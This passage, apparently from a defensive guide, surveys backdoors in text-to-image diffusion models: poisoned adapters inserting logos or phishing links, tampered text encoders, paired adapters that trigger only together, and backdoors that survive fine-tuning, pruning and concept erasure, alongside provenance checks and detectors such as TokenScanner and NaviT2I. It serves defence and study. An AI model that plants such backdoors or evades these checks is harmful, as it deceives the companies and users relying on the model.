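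The attack's success depends on the adapters' strengths and the words in the prompt. When the clean adapter had one and a half times the weight of the poisoned one, the phishing attack succeeded in 29% of pictures if the prompt contained only the attacker's word, and in 75% if it also contained the word that activates the poisoned adapter's advertised style. In tests of one adapter, success in three of the four scenarios rose from near zero to above 90% as the adapter's strength increased from 0.5 to 1. The retailer should therefore test an adapter at the strength its product will use, with the advertised activation words in the prompts.

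Ordinary prompts can sometimes expose the logo attack. The logo appeared in 8% to 24% of pictures whose prompts didn't ask for it, depending on the sampler (the algorithm that carries out the denoising steps). At 8%, a tester who generated 36 pictures would have about a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The phishing link never appeared by accident in the same tests, so testing with ordinary prompts would have missed it.

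The sites' upload checks missed the attack, but the researchers kept the poisoned uploads private and deleted them afterwards, so the study doesn't show that poisoned adapters are spreading among real users. The researchers also didn't test whether later scans or user reports would have caught the uploads. Both sites acknowledged the findings without giving detailed plans to fix the problem.

### Text encoders and pairs of adapters

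An attacker can also tamper with the text encoder and leave the denoising network alone. Newer models often have several text encoders, and the number an attacker must tamper with depends on the goal. In *Tuning Just Enough*, Chen, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3, which has three. Tampering with one was enough to replace an object in nearly every triggered picture. Changing the style took two, and reliably replacing the whole scene took all three. The researchers trained small adapters with less than 0.2% as many parameters as the encoders, and the quality of ordinary pictures hardly changed.

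A company that checks only the denoising network could miss such an attack. It should compare every text encoder with the official release, especially if it downloaded one separately to save memory or improve prompt-following.

Testing adapters one at a time can also miss poisoning. *LoRango* (2026) describes two adapters that each work normally alone but add a planted change to the picture when a user loads them together. The second adapter responds to a pattern that the first one creates inside the network, so the user's prompt needs no trigger. The planted change appeared in about 98% of pictures with the matching pair, compared with 3% to 5% with either adapter alone. It still appeared in 87% to 99% of pictures when the researchers loaded four unrelated adapters alongside the pair. The main tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. Tests on Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX used only 20 pictures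 per condition.

Ten adapters form 45 pairs, which a company could test with ordinary prompts, but the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of adapters. A company with a large collection could limit users to combinations it has tested.

### Checking where the weights came from

Before examining a model's behaviour, a company can check the file's origin by comparing its hash with the one the developer published. This works only if the published hash comes from a trustworthy source, because an attacker who controls the download page can replace both the file and the hash.

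Signing the model addresses that weakness. As with Content Credentials, the publisher signs the files' hashes with a private key. The company checks the signature with the publisher's public key, which it should obtain from somewhere other than the download page. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key signed these exact files. It doesn't prove that the signer trained the model on clean data, or that nobody stole the key.

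Many older checkpoints use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs when the file is loaded. A malicious checkpoint could steal passwords before the model generates an image. The safetensors format stores only numbers and a short description of them, so loading the file doesn't run code from it. But those numbers can still encode a backdoor, and a repository may include separate code that the format doesn't control.

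Declared lineage is the uploader's statement of which base model and adapters a file came from. On Hugging Face, it usually appears on the model card. The company can check part of it by subtracting the official base weights $W$ from the downloaded weights $W'$:

$$D = W' - W$$

If the uploader merged only one rank-16 adapter into the base, $D$ should have a rank of at most 16 in every layer, apart from rounding errors. Five such adapters could raise the rank to 80. If the rank is higher than the listed adapters can explain, the uploader's account is incomplete. The same is true if the text encoder has changed but the uploader mentions only the denoising network. This calculation can confirm the base model, but it can't show which images the uploader trained on.

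### Identifying a model from its pictures

A company with only API access can't compute hashes or subtract weights, but it may still be able to tell which model made a picture. In *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026) trained a small network to recognise the faint texture that each model leaves in its pictures.

The software divides a picture into patches of 64 by 64 pixels. For each patch $p_i$, the network $f$ gives every candidate model a score. The software then chooses the model with the highest weighted total:

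$$\hat y = \arg\max_k \sum_i w_i f_k(p_i)$$

where $f_k(p_i)$ is the score for model $k$ and the weights $w_i$ correct for patches that overlap at the edges. In a smaller test with 20 models, one patch gave the right answer 87% of the time, and all the patches together gave it 98.6% of the time.

The method identified the source of 98.9% of pictures in a set from 25 models, and 95.0% in a set that other people had collected from 27 models. A version trained on degraded images handled moderate compression, resizing and cropping, but did less well on heavy blur.

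Most mistakes were between models in the same family. The method also tended to identify an unseen fine-tuned model as a known, related one. This limits its use for checking community checkpoints, because a poisoned version of SDXL would probably still look like SDXL.

One experiment by Livne and colleagues suggests that forgery is possible. They added the fine texture of one model's picture to a real photograph, and as they strengthened the texture, the network increasingly attributed the photograph to that model. A match is therefore good evidence of an ordinary picture's source, but weaker evidence if a vendor is trying to deceive its customers. The researchers didn't test deliberate evasion or how settings such as the number of denoising steps affect the texture.

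| Check | What a good result proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file matches the one whose hash the company trusts | Whether that file was already poisoned |
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed these files | Whether the publisher's training data was clean |
| Safe file format | Loading the weights doesn't run code from the file | What the model draws |
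| Declared lineage, checked by subtraction | The weights are consistent with the stated base and changes | What the changes do, and which images produced them |
| Identification from pictures | The pictures resemble those of a known model | Which fine-tuned version made them, and whether it has a backdoor |

None of these checks would have stopped the poisoned adapters on Civitai, because their uploader could have signed them, saved them as safetensors files and named the correct base model.

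### Looking for a backdoor in an adapter's weights

A defender can instead look for signs of a backdoor in the weights, for example by training a classifier on known clean and poisoned adapters. Chen and colleagues trained PEFTGuard, an existing detector, on 200 adapters of each kind. In its best configurations, it detected all 50 poisoned test adapters but also flagged 16 of the 50 clean ones. When the poisoned adapters had a different target from those in training, it again detected all 50 but flagged at least 22 clean ones.

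TokenScanner, which Liu and Zhang published in September 2026, needs no examples of poisoned adapters. It looks for a word to which the adapter responds unusually strongly. An attacker usually repeats the trigger in many training captions, and each repetition changes the weights in a similar direction.

The calculation is the reverse of the one for clean fine-tuning. If $n$ training examples contain the trigger, and $\bar h_t$ is the part of the trigger's vector that stays the same in every caption, the adapter's weight change is roughly

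$$\Delta W \approx -\eta\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\delta_i\Big)\bar h_t^{\top}$$

For a word $w$ with vector $h(w)$, the adapter's response is therefore roughly proportional to $\bar h_t \cdot h(w)$. It should be large for the trigger and for words with similar vectors, and small for unrelated words. Liu and Zhang found that the trigger generally ranked higher among words when it appeared in a larger share of the training captions.

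The scan covers every token that the text encoder recognises, including parts of words. The software inserts each one into four neutral prompts, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and measures how strongly the adapter responds. In the denoising network it examines cross-attention, which uses one matrix (the key) to decide how much each token affects each part of the picture and another (the value) to determine what the token contributes. The token's score is

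$$S_{\text{net}}(w) = \operatorname{median}\big(\lVert \Delta W_K h(w)\rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta W_V h(w)\rVert\big)$$

where $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$ are the adapter's changes to the key and value matrices, and the median covers all the prompts and cross-attention layers. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, the software computes a second score:

$$S_{\text{text}}(w) = \operatorname{median}\,\lVert h'(w) - h(w)\rVert$$

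Here $h'(w)$ and $h(w)$ are the token's vectors with and without the adapter, respectively. Liu and Zhang describe this as a median over the prompts, but their printed formula takes the maximum.

The next step turns the token scores into one score for the whole adapter. For the denoising network, this is the sum of the five highest token scores divided by the sum of the twenty highest:

$$A_{\text{net}} = \frac{\sum_{\text{top }5} S_{\text{net}}(w)}{\sum_{\text{top }20} S_{\text{net}}(w)}$$

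If all twenty tokens score the same, the result is 0.25. If five score 10 and the other fifteen score 1, it is 50/65, or about 0.77. A high value means the adapter reacts mainly to a few tokens. For the text encoder, the adapter's score is the highest token score.

The software converts each of these scores to a percentile among clean adapters that change the same parts of the model. If there are two percentiles, it uses the higher. It flags any adapter that reaches the 90th percentile, so by design it wrongly flags about 10% of clean adapters.

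### How well TokenScanner works

Liu and Zhang tested TokenScanner on 840 poisoned adapters and 840 popular adapters from public sites, which they treated as clean. The poisoned set covered four attacks in a total of seven versions, with 120 adapters per version. TokenScanner flagged 811 of the poisoned adapters (a true positive rate of 96.55%) and 92 of the clean ones (a false positive rate of 10.95%). It caught 96% of the adapters that used the ordinary-word attack from *Customization under Fire*. Its lowest detection rate was 80%, on an older attack, VillanDiffusion. A stricter threshold reduced the false positive rate to 5.24% but lowered the true positive rate to 84.29%.

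The researchers also checked whether the software was only detecting differences in training settings. For six of the seven versions, they trained clean adapters with the same settings as the poisoned ones, and the software flagged none of them.

An alarm alone is weak evidence, because if one adapter in 100 were poisoned, about 92% of the flagged ones would be clean. TokenScanner also lists the tokens with the highest scores, and the top five included part of the true trigger for 99.4% of the poisoned adapters. The retailer could generate pictures with each of those five tokens and look for unexpected content. The advertised activation word will probably be on the list even if the adapter is clean, since an honest creator also repeats that word in the captions. The scan takes at most 3.4 seconds on Stable Diffusion 1.5, excluding the time to load the model.

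All 1,680 adapters in the main test were for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Liu and Zhang also ran small tests on two newer models, Hunyuan-DiT and SANA, with four triggers. The method worked well in all but one case, in which more than 900 similar tokens also scored highly. The researchers restored detection by using the top 1,000 tokens in the formula instead of the top five, but a company checking an unknown adapter wouldn't know to do this. There are no results for FLUX.2 or Qwen-Image-2.1, so a company using those models would have to collect clean reference adapters and set its own threshold.

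The method also depends on the backdoor having a text trigger, so it would probably miss the paired adapters in LoRango, which respond to each other, and an adapter that adds a logo to pictures regardless of the prompt. A backdoor triggered by two common words together might also be harder to find if neither word has a strong effect alone.

### Detectors that run while customers use the model

Other detectors examine each prompt or picture while the product is running. T2IShield (2024) checks cross-attention for unusual patterns. A trigger that controls the whole picture tends to dominate these patterns, but one that changes only an object or a small area may not.

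Zhai, Li and colleagues, in *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation*, developed NaviT2I to catch the subtler cases. It masks the important words of a prompt one at a time and measures how much each one affects the network's internal activity. For word $k$, the score is

$$V_k = \frac{\delta(c, c_k)}{\lVert \tau(c) - \tau(c_k)\rVert}$$

where $c$ is the prompt, $c_k$ is the prompt with that word masked, $\delta$ is the change in the network's activity, and $\tau$ is the text encoder. Dividing by the change in the encoded text keeps a word from looking suspicious just because it carries a lot of meaning. The software then divides the highest score in the prompt by the average of the lower ones. If the result is far above the usual value for clean prompts, it flags the prompt.

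NaviT2I needs only the first denoising step, because the prompt has its greatest effect at that step. The researchers compared it with T2IShield and with UFID, which generates four pictures per prompt and checks how similar they are. The AUC in the table is the probability that a prompt with a trigger scores as more suspicious than a clean one, averaged over eight attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.4.

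| Detector | AUC | Time per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, better of two versions | 0.78 | 7.5 seconds |
| UFID | 0.69 | 33.0 seconds |
| NaviT2I | 0.96 | 1.2 seconds |

Later attacks were harder to catch. Liu and Zhang tested NaviT2I on 15 attack settings, with 500 triggered and 500 clean prompts for each. It caught 68% of the triggered prompts on average, with a false positive rate of 10%. Its detection rate was only 28% for the durable backdoor that survived clean fine-tuning, and 4% for the ordinary-word attack from *Customization under Fire*. A version of TokenScanner that scores the words in each prompt caught 96% on average, with a false positive rate of 3.7%. That version needs the clean base weights for comparison, and its results come from its own developers.

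T2IShield's results also depend on the attack. In *Awakening the Hydra*, its F1 score, which combines the share of triggers caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 8% to 32%. But on another backdoor, Grebe, Braun and colleagues (2025) found in *Erased but Not Forgotten* that a variant of T2IShield separated triggered prompts from clean ones with an AUC of 0.90.

A company that has only API access can't measure a model's attention or internal activity. *BlackMirror* (2026) describes a detector that needs only the prompt and the picture. It lists the objects in each and flags any that appear in only one. If a customer asks for a lamp on a table and the picture also contains a branded television, the detector would flag the television. Pictures from clean models often contain unrequested objects too, so an extra object is not enough to prove a backdoor.

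Detectors that examine prompts can't show that an adapter is safe before release, because they can detect poisoning only if the tester happens to enter the trigger. In their main test, Liu and Zhang gave NaviT2I the true trigger for every poisoned adapter. It still identified only 73% of the poisoned adapters and wrongly flagged 26% of the clean ones.

These detectors are more useful as a safeguard for a running product. At a false positive rate of 10%, a service with 10,000 clean prompts a day would get about 1,000 false alarms, so blocking every flagged prompt would annoy many customers. The retailer could instead rerun flagged prompts without the downloaded adapter. It should also save those prompts, because a word that recurs in them may be the trigger.

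### Whether fine-tuning or concept erasure removes a backdoor

Further fine-tuning on clean data does not reliably remove a backdoor, as the earlier results show. Pruning, which deletes some of the weights, is also unreliable. In tests, the durable backdoor still succeeded more than 97% of the time after the researchers pruned up to 30% of the weights. Heavier pruning suppressed the backdoor but also made ordinary pictures worse.

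Concept erasure is more targeted. It changes the weights so that the model can no longer draw a particular person, object or kind of scene. If the retailer found that a trigger produced explicit pictures, it might try to erase explicit content from the model.

Grebe and colleagues tested whether a backdoor could survive erasure. They linked a trigger to a celebrity's face in Stable Diffusion 1.4, planting the backdoor in the text encoder, in cross-attention, or throughout the denoising network. They then used five erasure methods to remove the celebrity. After erasure, the celebrity's name produced a recognisable face in fewer than 10% of pictures. The table shows how often the trigger still produced one, averaged over ten celebrities.

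| Erasure method | Backdoor in text encoder | Backdoor in cross-attention | Backdoor throughout denoising network |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0% | 69% | 82% |
| ESD-x | 0% | 16% | 55% |
| MACE | 10% | 0% | 49% |
| RECE | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Receler | 0% | 0% | 19% |

Erasure usually defeated the text-encoder backdoor, because that backdoor gives the trigger almost the same vector as the celebrity's name. When the denoising network stops generating the face for the name, it also stops generating it for the trigger. A backdoor throughout the denoising network links the trigger to the face separately, so the trigger can still produce the face after erasure stops the name from doing so.

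Receler removed the most, but it also damaged the model's ability to depict unrelated celebrities. The share of their pictures in which a classifier recognised them fell from 95% to about 63%. Grebe and colleagues found that, partway through Receler's training, the name no longer produced the face but the trigger still did about half the time, so a company that tested only the name would have stopped training too early.

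These tests assume that the defender knows what the attacker planted but not the trigger. Knowing the trigger should help a great deal. The BadT2I backdoor, for example, disappeared quickly when the training captions included its trigger. A company could use TokenScanner to find likely triggers, then fine-tune the model on clean pictures with those words in the captions. This could plausibly repair the model, but neither study tested the combination. *Backdoor Sentinel* (2026), which also aims to detect and remove backdoors, cites two 2025 papers on unlearning them and a third, *It Is Hard to Unlearn Dogged Backdoor Samples in Diffusion Models*.

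Replacing the weights is safer than repairing them. If the backdoor is in the retailer's style adapter and the retailer kept that file separate, it can delete the file. If it merged the adapter but still has the file and knows the strength it used, it can subtract $\alpha BA$ from the merged weights. If the base model is tampered with, the retailer should download a clean one from a source it can verify and retrain its adapter on the 2,000 photos. Reusing the old adapter would save time, but it was trained with the tampered base and may not work as well with a clean one.
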